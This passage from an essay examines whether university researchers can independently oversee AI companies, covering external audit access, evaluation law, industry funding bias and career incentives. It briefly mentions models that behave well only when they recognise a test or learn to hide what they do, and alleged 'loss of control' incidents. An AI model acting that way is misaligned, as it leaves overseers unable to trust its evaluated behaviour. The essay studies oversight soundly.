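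Less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI was not providing the access it had promised and was limiting the evaluation to one part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. He said the assessors had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, transcripts, monitoring tools and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that neither side had publicly named a specific request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't easily judge who is right. Nightingale predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

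The dispute is some evidence that evaluators don't keep quiet just to protect their access. It also shows that they can do little besides speak up when they disagree with a company, because Apollo has no legal right to the records it wants.

### Why the absence of universities matters

None of the four assessors is a university. Academics would find it hard to fit four months in OpenAI's offices around teaching and thesis work. Professors could take leave and join one of these teams, but under OpenAI's confidentiality and redaction rules they would lose much of the freedom to publish that makes their independence useful.

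The limits of black-box access are a serious problem for the claim that alignment researchers are worth keeping in universities mainly for oversight. Medical researchers can find many of a chatbot's mistakes by asking it questions. Alignment researchers want to know whether a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, or learned in training to hide what it does, and black-box access is least useful for answering those questions.

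Supporters of the claim can reply that embedded assessors will cover only a small part of what needs checking, because they work on agreed questions at one company, mostly in short projects. Longpre argued in his talk that companies' own testers probably don't include a fluent speaker of every language their products handle. A professor can compare several companies' products without asking any of the companies, and publish the result the same day.

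Alignment researchers in universities can also use open-weight models to develop better ways of detecting deception, which embedded assessors could then apply to secret models. This research might be the academics' most valuable contribution to oversight, though the claim treats research as secondary.

### Companies' reasons for limiting access

The companies have good reasons to be careful. If someone stole a model's internal numbers, they could run it without the developer's safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, warns that detailed documents about safeguards could help people get around them. Repeating a company's own tests exactly may also require trade secrets, or computer systems that the company can't share securely. CNA reports that companies also worry that evaluators working in their offices could take proprietary information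 to rivals. The field is small, so an evaluator who visits one company may well join another within a year or so.

Companies can reduce many of these risks while still giving outsiders access. Casper and colleagues describe a system in which evaluators can run almost any experiment on a model but can't copy it, because it stays on the company's computers. They also suggest secure rooms and confidentiality agreements like those auditors sign in other industries. OpenAI used similar precautions in the summer review, when it accompanied the evaluators on site and gave them devices that never left the building. These measures protect secrets, but a company may still be tempted to call information secret because it is embarrassing.

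Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a company that sees them in advance can train a model to answer them, and questions about dangerous biology may be risky to circulate. One way to protect both sides is to run the test in a sealed computing environment. The evaluator can't copy the model, the company can't read the questions, and only results that both have agreed to release come out. This could help university researchers in particular, since they wouldn't have to work in a company's offices. The method suits a fixed list of questions better than an investigation in which researchers choose each experiment based on the last result. The evaluator would also need proof that the model in the sealed environment is the one the company uses, and the company would still have to agree to the test.

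### What the law requires

When the White House accord came out, no law required AI companies to use outside evaluators, according to NPR. Kokotajlo argued that only a legal mandate, including rules on how extensive the evaluations must be, would correct the imbalance of power.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to test them, but allows the developers' own staff to do the testing. The European Commission can also evaluate a model to check compliance or investigate a serious risk. It can appoint independent experts for this and request access to the model, including its source code. Those experts could include academics, but they would be working for the Commission and couldn't start an investigation on their own.

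Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, agree to bring in qualified outside evaluators for their riskiest models, with some exceptions, such as when they look for evaluators and can't find any. They also agree to give some outside evaluators free access after release, and not to retaliate legally or technically against evaluators who follow certain rules. This is close to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues wanted, except that each company sets the criteria for choosing the evaluators.

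California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose how much they involved outside evaluators, though a developer could comply by reporting that it used none.

In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reports. If the case goes ahead, a court could order OpenAI to hand over internal records that it can refuse to give academic researchers.

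## Company funding of academics and its effect on research

AI companies control much of what outsiders can see, and they also fund some of the outsiders' research. A company can give a professor a grant, cover a doctoral student's stipend, donate computing time or sponsor a conference. The argument for keeping alignment researchers in universities as a check on AI companies depends on academics being freer than company staff to judge those companies. Academics who need the companies' money may have less of that freedom, even if they have tenure.

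### How common company money is

The best-known count of academics with company funding is now several years old. For *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) searched the websites and CVs of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for grants and awards from 14 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, Facebook and OpenAI. Of the 149 professors whose funding they could establish, 77 (52%) had received company money at some point in their careers.

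Abdalla and Abdalla couldn't classify another 118 professors, who had not published enough information about their funding. The true share would be 29% if none of the 118 had ever taken company money, and 73% if all of them had. The 52% is a good estimate only if professors who list their funding resemble those who don't. The figure also counts a single award from decades earlier the same as a grant that pays for half a laboratory today. When Abdalla and Abdalla added doctoral funding and past jobs, including internships, the share with some financial tie rose to 84% of those they could classify.

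The researchers were most concerned about professors who had published on AI ethics. Of the 33 whose funding they could establish, 19 (58%) had received company money. But the share was also 58% among all AI researchers in the four departments (48 of 83), so the figures give no evidence that companies sought out people who studied ethics.

Counting papers gives a much lower figure than counting people, because a professor with one company grant may write most of their papers without it. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, searched the funding acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share funded by companies was about 10% from 2018 to 2022, peaking at 11% in 2020 and falling to 9% in 2022. Public bodies and nonprofits had funded about half. The true figure for companies is probably higher, since researchers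 sometimes forget to acknowledge a funder and may not think of free computing as funding. Company-funded papers were also cited more, typically 86 times compared with 44 for papers with other funding, though this may be because companies picked researchers who were already successful.

Bosten and Kleinberg's conflict-of-interest study measured company affiliations rather than grants. They found that more than a third of the language-processing papers published in 2024 listed a company affiliation, up from less than a quarter before 2018. Company staff alone wrote fewer than 3% of all the papers in the study, so the great majority of papers with a company affiliation were collaborations with outside co-authors.

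Readers often can't tell which researchers have ties to a company. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for authors who had taken money from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, worked for one of them, or collaborated with its employees. They counted only ties from the previous three to five years, depending on the period covered by the journal's rules. About 49% of the articles had at least one author with such a tie, but a reader could identify one from the article itself in only 20%. Of the 227 articles that explicitly declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie.

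These figures include some fairly weak ties. The most common was a past collaboration with a company employee, and a single author with one was enough for the whole article to count. Only 21% of the authors had any tie, but a tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the companies' support, measured in years of funding or collaboration. Nearly all authors who published often in these journals had a tie, as did about a third of the academic editors who decided what to publish. Most researchers in a field can therefore be independent while its most prominent members have long relationships with the companies.

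None of the four studies reports separate figures for AI safety. Abdalla and Abdalla came closest by looking at ethics and fairness, but they collected their data before Anthropic existed. The two studies of AI papers probably include some alignment research without identifying it, and the fourth is about social media. Taken together, the studies suggest that many alignment researchers in computer science departments have likely received company money at some point, but they provide little evidence of how much those researchers depend on it now.

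### How money can bias honest work

A company can influence research by choosing the question, without asking for a particular answer. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a study of research projects sponsored by the food industry. About 40% of the projects looked at lack of exercise as a cause of poor health, while 10% looked at highly processed food. Even if every exercise study was accurate, readers would still get a lopsided picture of what causes obesity.

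Bak-Coleman and colleagues found a similar pattern in social media research, where company ties were unusually common in work on why people share misinformation and rare in work on how the platforms operate. They couldn't tell whether the companies had changed what researchers studied or had supported people who already preferred the subject less awkward for the companies. An AI company might similarly be more willing to fund research on how criminals misuse chatbots than on whether its own training teaches models to hide mistakes.

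Researchers also make many choices about method that could reasonably go either way. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) compares two standards of evidence used in research on Meta's platforms. When Meta's researchers measured benefits to users' well-being, they accepted results at a looser threshold than scientists normally use. When Meta and academics studied possible harms around the 2020 American election, they used a stricter one. An apparent fall in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform failed the stricter test but would have passed the looser one. Both standards are defensible, but using the looser one for benefits and the stricter one for harms makes the product look better. An AI evaluator has even more choices, such as how many times to try to make a model fail, what counts as a failure and when to stop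 testing.

Money can also lead researchers to censor themselves. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), the cardiologist Adrian Hernandez recalled a very large drug trial that ended in 2011 with fairly neutral results. The sponsor lost interest in further analysis, but a colleague advised him to keep the data because it could make his career. Hernandez pointed out that another company might later want the data, which could draw him towards questions that suited that company. This kind of influence is hard to detect because the company may never have paid the researcher.

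Fear of losing support can have the same effect. Researchers who study social media often depend on data that a platform can withdraw. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, X told some of them to delete the data they had collected or pay $42,000 a month. An alignment lab that relies on donated access to Claude or GPT is in a similar position and may quietly put off a project that would embarrass the donor.

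The most direct evidence from AI researchers is *A Study of Industry Influence in the Field of AI Research* (Berman, Williams and Cohen, 2025), based on interviews with 90 academics in university AI networks. These academics used companies' interest to pursue their own goals, but at times put the companies' goals first. They had also adopted the companies' preference for methods that work in many settings. That preference could count against slow, specialised evaluation, such as testing a chatbot's advice to patients with one disease. Interviews can't show how often these influences changed a finding, and people may not notice when they do.

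Berman and colleagues also found that university leaders and national research funders encouraged company investment. This gives the university itself a conflict of interest, which a professor's disclosure form won't reveal. A professor who has never taken a company grant may work for a dean who is negotiating a large one. Abdalla and Abdalla describe how Imperial Tobacco withheld its usual funding from a law conference at the University of Toronto, punishing the faculty because law students had helped bring about criminal charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor.

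Their AI example is weaker. The Vector Institute, a research centre in Toronto, got about a third of its money from companies, and Abdalla and Abdalla thought it had kept mostly quiet about ethical problems its funders caused. They acknowledge that the money may not have been the reason. Many research institutes, including government-funded ones, say little about their funders' ethics.

### How a field can become biased when nobody changes their mind

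Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, describe one way company money can bias a whole field without affecting any researcher's judgement. Their main example is a group of drugs that doctors gave in the 1980s to people with irregular heartbeats. An irregular heartbeat often comes before a heart attack, so many cardiologists expected suppressing it to save lives.

Researchers disagreed about how to test drugs for irregular heartbeat. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard wanted to know whether patients lived longer, which took years and cost a lot. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether the heartbeat became more regular, which took days or weeks. The drugs did well on the quick test, and drug companies funded the researchers who used it. Those researchers published a great deal, wrote textbooks and advised the American drug regulator. When Winkle found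 signs of deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts.

In 1989 a large trial showed that the drugs increased patients' risk of dying. By one estimate they had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands. Morganroth had held the same views before he worked with the companies, so he could truthfully have said that their money hadn't changed his mind.

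The same thing could happen in AI evaluation. Suppose a popular model has a serious flaw, and 100 researchers each publish one test of it a year. Fifty use a thorough method that finds the flaw 60% of the time, and 50 use a milder method that finds it 20% of the time. Each year, 40 of the 100 papers would report the flaw, 30 from the first group and 10 from the second.

The developer then funds the researchers who use the milder method, perhaps because it thinks their method is better. Each of these researchers now publishes two papers a year. As older researchers retire, universities replace them with people trained in existing laboratories, and the laboratories that publish the most train the most people. The table shows what happens if the funding continues and each new generation learns the two methods in proportion to the papers published with them.

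| | Researchers using the thorough method | Researchers using the milder method | Papers a year | Papers reporting the flaw | Share reporting the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the funding | 50 | 50 | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| After the funding doubles the second group's output | 50 | 50 | 150 | 50 | 33% |
| After one generation of hiring | 33 | 67 | 167 | 47 | 28% |
| After two generations | 20 | 80 | 180 | 44 | 24% |

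Nobody in this example lies, hides a result or changes their method. A government adviser who reads the whole literature would still be more reassured than before, even though the model is just as flawed.

But the number of papers reporting the flaw rises at first, from 40 to 50, because even the milder method sometimes finds it. Extra research helps critics no matter who funds it, because they need only one convincing demonstration of a fault. Industrial selection does more harm when people judge a model's safety from the overall pattern of results, as they tend to do with risks that no single experiment can settle.

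Holman and Bruner tested the idea with a computer simulation of 20 researchers choosing between two treatments. The simulated researchers updated their beliefs rationally on the evidence, and funding did not affect their judgement. Even so, modest company funding made the group less likely to settle on the better treatment. The effect disappeared if everyone used the same method, because the company could then no longer select researchers by their method.

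The simulation also suggests that public money can make the problem worse. In the example above, suppose a public funder can pay for 50 extra papers once the company has started its funding. If the funder rewards the researchers who publish most, all 50 go to those the company favours, and the share of papers reporting the flaw falls from 33% to 30%. If it ignores the papers that the company paid for, both groups look equally productive, and splitting the money evenly between them would raise the share to 35%. Funders might find this hard, since it means overlooking good work on a researcher's CV.

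Alignment research meets some of the conditions for industrial selection. Its methods are new, researchers disagree about which tests are valid, and a few prolific laboratories train many of the newcomers. However, nobody has shown that AI companies choose which academics to fund in this way. An AI company also has a reason to fund thorough testers, because a flaw that an outsider finds early may be easy to fix. The drug companies in this case seem to have lacked that reason, since a drug's chemistry is harder to change than a model's training.

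### What medicine can and can't tell us

The best evidence that company money is associated with different results comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by the international medical review organisation Cochrane, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies reported results favourable to the product 1.27 times as often as other studies, and reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often. Their conclusions were also less likely to match their own results.

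Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. The evidence was too limited to show whether sponsored studies reported fewer harms. This gap is significant for AI safety, where evaluators are usually looking for harms.

Readers probably couldn't have spotted the bias by checking each study's methods. Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on standard checks, such as how they assigned patients to treatments, and did better at keeping people from knowing who received which treatment (blinding).

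The difference could be innocent if companies mostly pay to test products that already look promising. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, controlled for this by comparing trials of the same combinations of psychiatric drugs under different sponsors. A drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer was involved in the trial, according to Drug Discovery News. Part of the gap arose because unfavourable trials were less likely to be published. But *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* lists 11 earlier studies of surgical research, of which five found a link between sponsorship and positive results and six did not.

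There are good reasons to expect a similar effect in AI. Companies in both industries make money if outsiders find their products safe and effective, and researchers in both make choices that affect their results. Researchers may have more room to reach a convenient result in AI evaluation, because it has fewer agreed methods than clinical trials.

But the medical figures include trials that companies ran themselves, which are closer to an AI company's own safety tests than to a professor's grant. A drug company usually pays for a test of a particular product and has a direct interest in the result. An AI company's grant may pay for much more general work, such as a new way to monitor agents. Much of alignment research is probably closer to basic science, and *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* notes that researchers know less about how company money affects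 basic science.

AI evaluations are also much easier to repeat than clinical trials. A sceptical student can rerun a published chatbot test in an afternoon, whereas few people can recruit thousands of heart patients to check a doubtful result. Repetition gives less protection against doubtful results when the test is expensive or the model is unreleased.

The medical evidence is therefore a reason to be suspicious when a company funds an evaluation of its own model, especially if the result is reassuring. But it doesn't show that the 27% figure applies to AI, or that a company grant for general alignment research has the same effect as paying for a drug trial.

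### The comparison with tobacco companies

Abdalla and Abdalla compare technology companies with the tobacco industry. In 1954, after scientists had linked smoking to lung cancer, tobacco companies ran a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate with those who protected public health. They also set up a body to fund research by independent scientists. By 1986 it had spent more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers.

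Much of the research that tobacco companies funded was sound, but most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of smoking. Lawyers often chose the projects and turned down proposals that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous. The companies later told juries that their support for universities was evidence of social responsibility.

Abdalla and Abdalla see a parallel between the tobacco industry and the way technology companies began to fund work on AI ethics after the public became more critical of them. Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all announced programmes on responsible AI in the late 2010s. Abdalla and Abdalla don't claim that the companies set out to manipulate academics, and they acknowledge that they couldn't prove it. The tobacco industry's intentions became clear only when lawsuits forced it to release internal documents.

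They also concede that the analogy is imperfect and say they chose it partly to provoke a gut reaction. Colleagues who read early drafts had been defensive and thought peer review was enough protection. The tobacco comparison was meant to make them reconsider, since medical journals had peer review too. This is a fair answer to the point about peer review, but a comparison chosen for its emotional force can also make readers too sure that the two industries have similar motives.

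AI companies' motives differ from those of tobacco companies. Tobacco companies sold a product that killed many of its regular users, and they couldn't make it safe without losing the business. Most uses of AI are harmless or helpful, and companies can fix many of its faults and still sell it. Several AI companies also publicly warn that their technology could be catastrophic, whereas tobacco companies denied for decades that theirs was dangerous. A company that wants to control its future models needs alignment research that works.

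The comparison with tobacco is more useful for showing how company funding can influence which topics get studied. Tobacco companies paid for good research on the basic science of cancer, which drew attention away from cigarettes. An AI company could similarly fund excellent work on distant or technical problems while avoiding studies of how its current products affect users. Readers can look for this pattern without assuming it is deliberate.

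Companies themselves sometimes treat funding as a reason to doubt research. Abdalla and Abdalla describe how Google questioned critical research by the Campaign for Accountability, a nonprofit, because Oracle, another technology company, had funded it. The same reasoning would apply to research that Google funds.

### The dispute over undisclosed ties

In September 2024, while California was debating whether to regulate the most capable AI models, a group of prominent academics argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024) that far-reaching rules should rest on strong evidence of the risks. The short paper listed only a university or research institute for each of its 17 authors.

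Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, objected that five of the 17 also had roles at companies that regulation might affect. Joelle Pineau was vice-president of AI research at Meta. The other four had co-founded companies: Fei-Fei Li (World Labs), Percy Liang (Together AI), Ion Stoica (Databricks and Anyscale) and Gaël Varoquaux (:probabl). Casper and colleagues argued that policymakers might have read the paper very differently if they had known this.

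A note added to the paper in October 2024 reads, "Several authors have unlisted affiliations in addition to their listed university affiliation," and adds that the views are the authors' own. Casper and colleagues replied that this still didn't disclose the conflicts, since it named neither the people nor the companies. Their complaint is justified, because a legislator who read the note would know that some authors had other interests but would have to research all 17 to find out which ones. The group behind the paper did name many of its members' company roles, including those of Li, Liang and Stoica, in a longer article on the same subject in July 2025.

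It is harder to say whether the ties affected the argument. Demanding strong evidence before regulating suits companies that want to avoid regulation, and Casper and colleagues point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used the same demand to delay it. But the other 12 authors, whom the charge did not cover, also signed the paper. The paper called for more transparency from AI developers and a system for reporting harm, which companies might not welcome. Many people without company ties also agree that laws should rest on good evidence.

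The critics have views of their own. Casper and colleagues want early rules that require companies to disclose information, and Krueger helped grade the companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*. Their views affect their neutrality more than their independence from the companies, and anyone can check the facts they reported.

The episode raises doubts about whether universities provide independent oversight. The names Stanford, Berkeley and McGill presumably helped persuade readers that the paper was impartial. If academics can use a university's reputation for independence while also helping to run companies, policymakers will eventually stop treating a university affiliation as a sign of independence, even for professors with no company ties.

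### Critics with company money, and research that depends on it

Academics with company ties do criticise the companies. Two of the researchers behind the 2026 social media study, Jevin West and Carl Bergstrom, belong to a University of Washington centre that has received money and computing credits from Microsoft. West was also named on a $50,000 Meta grant in 2018, though he received none of the money himself. They disclosed this in a paper that accuses technology companies, including Meta and Microsoft, of having too much influence over research. Many of the cardiologists who led the 1989 trial had taken drug company money but still helped to show that the companies' drugs were killing people.

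These examples are good evidence that a grant doesn't necessarily buy silence. They are weaker evidence that grants have no effect, because nobody can identify the criticism that other funded researchers decided not to write. The 1989 trial also came after doctors had prescribed the drugs widely for years. Funded researchers eventually corrected the mistake, but patients would have been better off if someone had paid for the slower test earlier.

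Another reply is that some research would not exist without the companies. Abdalla and Abdalla themselves say it is nearly impossible to do critical work without access to systems that companies protect as trade secrets. Bak-Coleman and colleagues don't want a complete separation, because collaboration can give academics data they couldn't otherwise get and help turn their ideas into better products. A professor who refuses company money may come to depend on a few private donors, which creates other conflicts of interest.

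Meta's study of the 2020 election shows the benefits and drawbacks of such a collaboration for academics. They could run experiments on the platform, which no outsider could have done alone. But Meta had to approve every experiment, and an independent observer called the arrangement "independence by permission". During the study, Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content. The first published papers did not disclose how these measures had affected what users saw, so reviewers couldn't take the effects into account. The research was probably still better than nothing, but readers could easily have mistaken it for a study of the platform under normal conditions.

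Whether company money is worth taking depends partly on the kind of work the professor does. Suppose Anthropic pays a professor to develop a better way to detect deception in models. Other researchers can test the method on a model they have deliberately trained to deceive, to see whether it works. The grant may have influenced the choice of problem, but it does little to make the result less useful. If the same professor publishes a judgement that Anthropic's latest model is safe enough to release, the grant makes that judgement less valuable even if it is right, because much of its value comes from the professor's independence.

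Company funding is a bigger problem for people who value academics mainly as a check on the companies than for people who value them mainly for their research. The first group should be willing to see universities turn down some useful grants, or at least stop recipients from evaluating their funders. Pooled grants, such as those from the Alignment Project, a fund led by the British government's AI Security Institute, weaken the link between any one company and any one professor. People who mainly value the research can accept most company grants and worry mainly about which topics those grants leave out.

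### What no study has measured

No study has counted how many alignment researchers in universities take money from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, or how much of their budgets that money covers. A short survey of the researchers could answer much of this. The companies' share could turn out to be reassuringly small, because private donors who worry about AI risk also fund a lot of this work.

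No one has compared the results of company-funded and independent tests of the same AI models, the way Oostrom did for drugs. Such a comparison is possible because researchers often test several companies' products in a single paper. Someone could collect papers that test both GPT and Claude, and check whether those with OpenAI funding rate GPT more highly than those with Anthropic funding or funding from neither company. They would have to compare papers that used the same model versions and similar tests, since the models change every few months.

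The effect of company funding is hardest to measure in the research that academics abandon or never propose. Interviews can turn up examples, but researchers may not want to admit that they avoided a subject, or may have persuaded themselves that it was uninteresting. A partial solution would be to check whether researchers' topics change more after their first company grant than those of similar applicants whom the company turned down. Companies would have to share their lists of unsuccessful applicants.

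Poor disclosure makes all of this harder. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that researchers can study funding bias in medicine because most clinical trial reports disclose who paid. Bosten and Kleinberg found that the main organisation behind language-processing conferences did not require authors to declare conflicts of interest, and suggested adding a checkbox to the submission form. Public records don't make up for missing disclosure. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked journal editors' CVs, they found that public data revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded the editors. A study that relied on such data would misclassify many company-funded researchers as independent, and would probably underestimate the effect of the funding.

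## Hopes of industry jobs and their effect on criticism

A researcher who has never taken a company's money may still hope to work for one. Economists call the effect of such hopes on current behavior "career concerns." This matters most for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. The companies whose models they test are among the best-paying employers in their field, and anyone deciding whether to hire them can read their papers.

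Stephen Casper, a Harvard professor and critic of black-box audits, thinks the prospect of industry jobs already affects academics. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) reports his remark that most people on his old floor at MIT had some idea of a future at Anthropic. Casper thinks just knowing that the companies are hiring can narrow the questions academics study and the policies they recommend. This is one critic's impression of his former colleagues, but there is very little other direct evidence about AI researchers.

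### What a critical paper might cost its author

Companies seem to notice what young researchers publish. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, studied about 18,000 people who first submitted a paper to ICLR, a leading AI conference, between 2017 and 2020. They compared authors whose papers were accepted with similar authors whose papers received similar reviewer ratings but were rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of six big technology companies by 2 to 6 percentage points over the next one to three years. The effect was largest for students and postdoctoral researchers, who also became about 10 percentage points more likely to join one of the conference's sponsors.

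The six companies included Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The study shows that publications help people get hired, but it doesn't test whether companies mind criticism. A recruiter may look only at the name of the conference, but students who expect an employer to look through their papers have a reason to care how the employer will react to them.

A simple estimate of what criticism costs a researcher is the fall in their chance of getting a company job multiplied by the extra pay the job would bring. The table gives this estimate for a doctoral student and a tenured star professor. The chances and the student's pay are invented. The professor's pay comes from *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026), which compares the top 1% of earners among AI researchers in industry and in universities.

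| | Academic pay | Extra pay in a company | Chance of a company job without the paper | Chance with the paper | Expected cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctoral student about to graduate | $100,000 | $250,000 | 30% | 24% | $15,000 |
| Star professor with tenure | $392,000 | $1.5 million | 2% | 1% | $15,000 |

The expected cost is the same for both, but it equals 15% of what the student would earn in a university and only about 4% of the professor's salary, which the professor is also sure of keeping. Tenure therefore makes the cost easier to bear but doesn't remove it. Most professors could not expect an offer like this one, so their cost would be much smaller.

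The calculation depends on researchers' beliefs, which may be wrong. Students may be cautious because they mistakenly think a company holds grudges. Criticism can also improve a student's prospects. If a paper impresses the company and raises the student's chance of a job from 30% to 35%, writing it is worth $12,500 a year.

Researchers who would turn down an industry job don't have to worry that criticizing companies will hurt their chances of getting one. In May 2026 Casper announced that he would never work for a Big Tech company. He said the idea came from a friend working in Congress, who claimed lawmakers prefer to hear from experts with some industry affiliation. If that is true, academics who rule out industry jobs may lose influence as well as money.

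### Supervisors whose students want internships

Professors who would never leave academia may still worry about their students' chances of getting jobs at AI companies. Many students hope to intern at one, partly because an internship can lead to a permanent job. A paper criticizing a company could hurt the chances of several students in the professor's lab, including some who had little to do with the paper.

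If the professor in the table has six students and the paper lowers each one's chance of a company job by 2 percentage points, the students' combined expected cost, at $250,000 a year in extra pay, is $30,000 a year. That is twice the professor's own. The professor doesn't bear the students' cost, but a conscientious supervisor may care about it more than about a job offer that will probably never come. Professors also recruit new students more easily when their graduates get good jobs.

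A supervisor could leave students' names off the paper. But then the students would get no credit for their work, so it may be easier to choose a different project.

### How strong the pull is

Akcigit and colleagues followed about 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021 by linking publication records to American government data on jobs and pay. In industry, the threshold for the top 1% of pay rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million a year, after adjusting for inflation. In universities, it rose from $301,000 to $392,000. The industry figures are probably too low because they leave out unexercised share options.

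The gap was much smaller for ordinary researchers. Between 2011 and 2021, men earned an average of about $158,000 in industry and $93,000 in universities, while women earned $113,000 and $77,000. With the men's gap of $65,000, the student in the example would lose an expected $3,900 a year instead of $15,000. Career concerns are therefore likely to be strongest among people the highest-paying companies might hire, who may include many of the best evaluators.

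In 2021 about 6.6% of academic AI researchers under 40 moved to industry, compared with 1.1% of older ones. About 70% of those who left were still in industry five years later. The sample includes some doctoral students on university payrolls, so part of the difference between the age groups reflects students graduating. It also covers AI research in general, not just AI safety, and "industry" means any employer that isn't a university, including hospitals and banks.

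The data end before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and the pull of industry jobs has probably grown since. *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, cites Stanford figures on where people go after a doctorate in AI. In 2011, about 41% went into industry and 42% into academia. By 2022, the shares were 71% and 20%. A student who expects to work in industry has more reason to care what companies think than one who has a good chance of becoming a professor.

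Universities may also have become less attractive in themselves. In *Before the Exodus?*, Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026) surveyed young scientists in the United States and found that barely half thought they were likely to stay in academia, down 22 percentage points from six months earlier. The survey covered all scientific fields, so AI companies can explain only a little of the fall.

### Who has moved, and the reasons they gave

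In July 2026 The Atlantic counted at least 80 current or former professors at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. The count was rough and included physicists, mathematicians and philosophers, so it doesn't measure how many alignment researchers have left academia. According to 爱范儿, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati said that "I'm going to join Anthropic" had become a running joke among academics.

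Some of those who moved did study safety or related questions. 张, in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, summarises a report by The Information on that year's departures, including those of Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois, who joined Meta in July. Both are known for research on whether AI systems can be trusted. The article attributes the departures mainly to the companies' computing power, but quotes neither researcher.

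Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, and announced minutes later that he was joining OpenAI's safety division. A year earlier he had co-written a paper on ways that AI could kill most or all of humanity. According to BetaKit, he called AI safety the most important question of our time and thought a machine learning laboratory was the best place to work on it. Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor who joined Google DeepMind, said she needed the data, computing power and budget that frontier safety research requires.

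People rarely say they are changing jobs for the money, so these explanations may understate the importance of pay. But they are plausible, and they suggest that the calculation above omits non-financial motives. A researcher who believes that the most important safety work happens inside the companies could lose the chance to do it by offending them, and would regret this even if the pay were the same. Career concerns may therefore affect people who care a great deal about safety at least as much as those who mainly want to be rich.

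Many professors move to industry without resigning. Stanford lets tenured professors take two years of unpaid leave in every seven to work in the private sector, according to The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026). A professor who has just returned from a company, or plans to go back, has a more definite reason to stay on good terms with it than a student with a vague hope of a job. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expects most of his colleagues on leave at AI companies to stay there. He said it would be very hard to give up a company's resources and return to working with students who have little equipment.

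Professors could once avoid this choice more easily by working for a company part-time. Fortune (2025) reports that academics disagree about whether such joint posts have become rarer. In the data Akcigit and colleagues used, the share of academic AI researchers with a second job outside universities rose from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021. These figures are probably undercounts because the data leave out most consulting.

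### What other overseers do before changing jobs

No study has measured whether AI researchers go easier on companies they hope to join. Economists have studied the question in other professions, where people who oversee companies often go on to work for them or their lawyers. They usually consider two hypotheses. Overseers may be lenient to please a possible employer, which economists call rent-seeking, or they may be tough to show their skill, which is called the human capital hypothesis.

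Some of the best evidence of leniency toward prospective employers comes from patent examiners. They decide whether inventions deserve patents, and some later join the law firms that file applications. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked just over a million American applications to their examiners and to the firms that later hired some of them. Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them.

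An examiner might simply think highly of a firm, and both approve its applications and want to work there for that reason. Tabakovic and Wollmann deal with this problem by writing an examiner's decision as an equation:

generosity to a firm = θ × the examiner's wish to work there + what the examiner thinks the firm deserves

Tabakovic and Wollmann tested whether patent examiners' wish for a job affected their decisions. Nobody can observe that wish directly, so they used location, which should affect where examiners wanted to work but not how good an application was. Examiners who left the patent office were 6.2% to 11% more generous to firms in the same postal district as their future employer, even though those firms never hired them. They also favoured firms near their old universities, whereas examiners who stayed did not.

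The leniency was greatest in years when firms were hiring many examiners. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers later received 21% to 27% fewer citations, which suggests that the leniency let weaker inventions through. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that this doesn't require a secret deal. An unspoken understanding, or a wish not to annoy anyone, would produce the same pattern.

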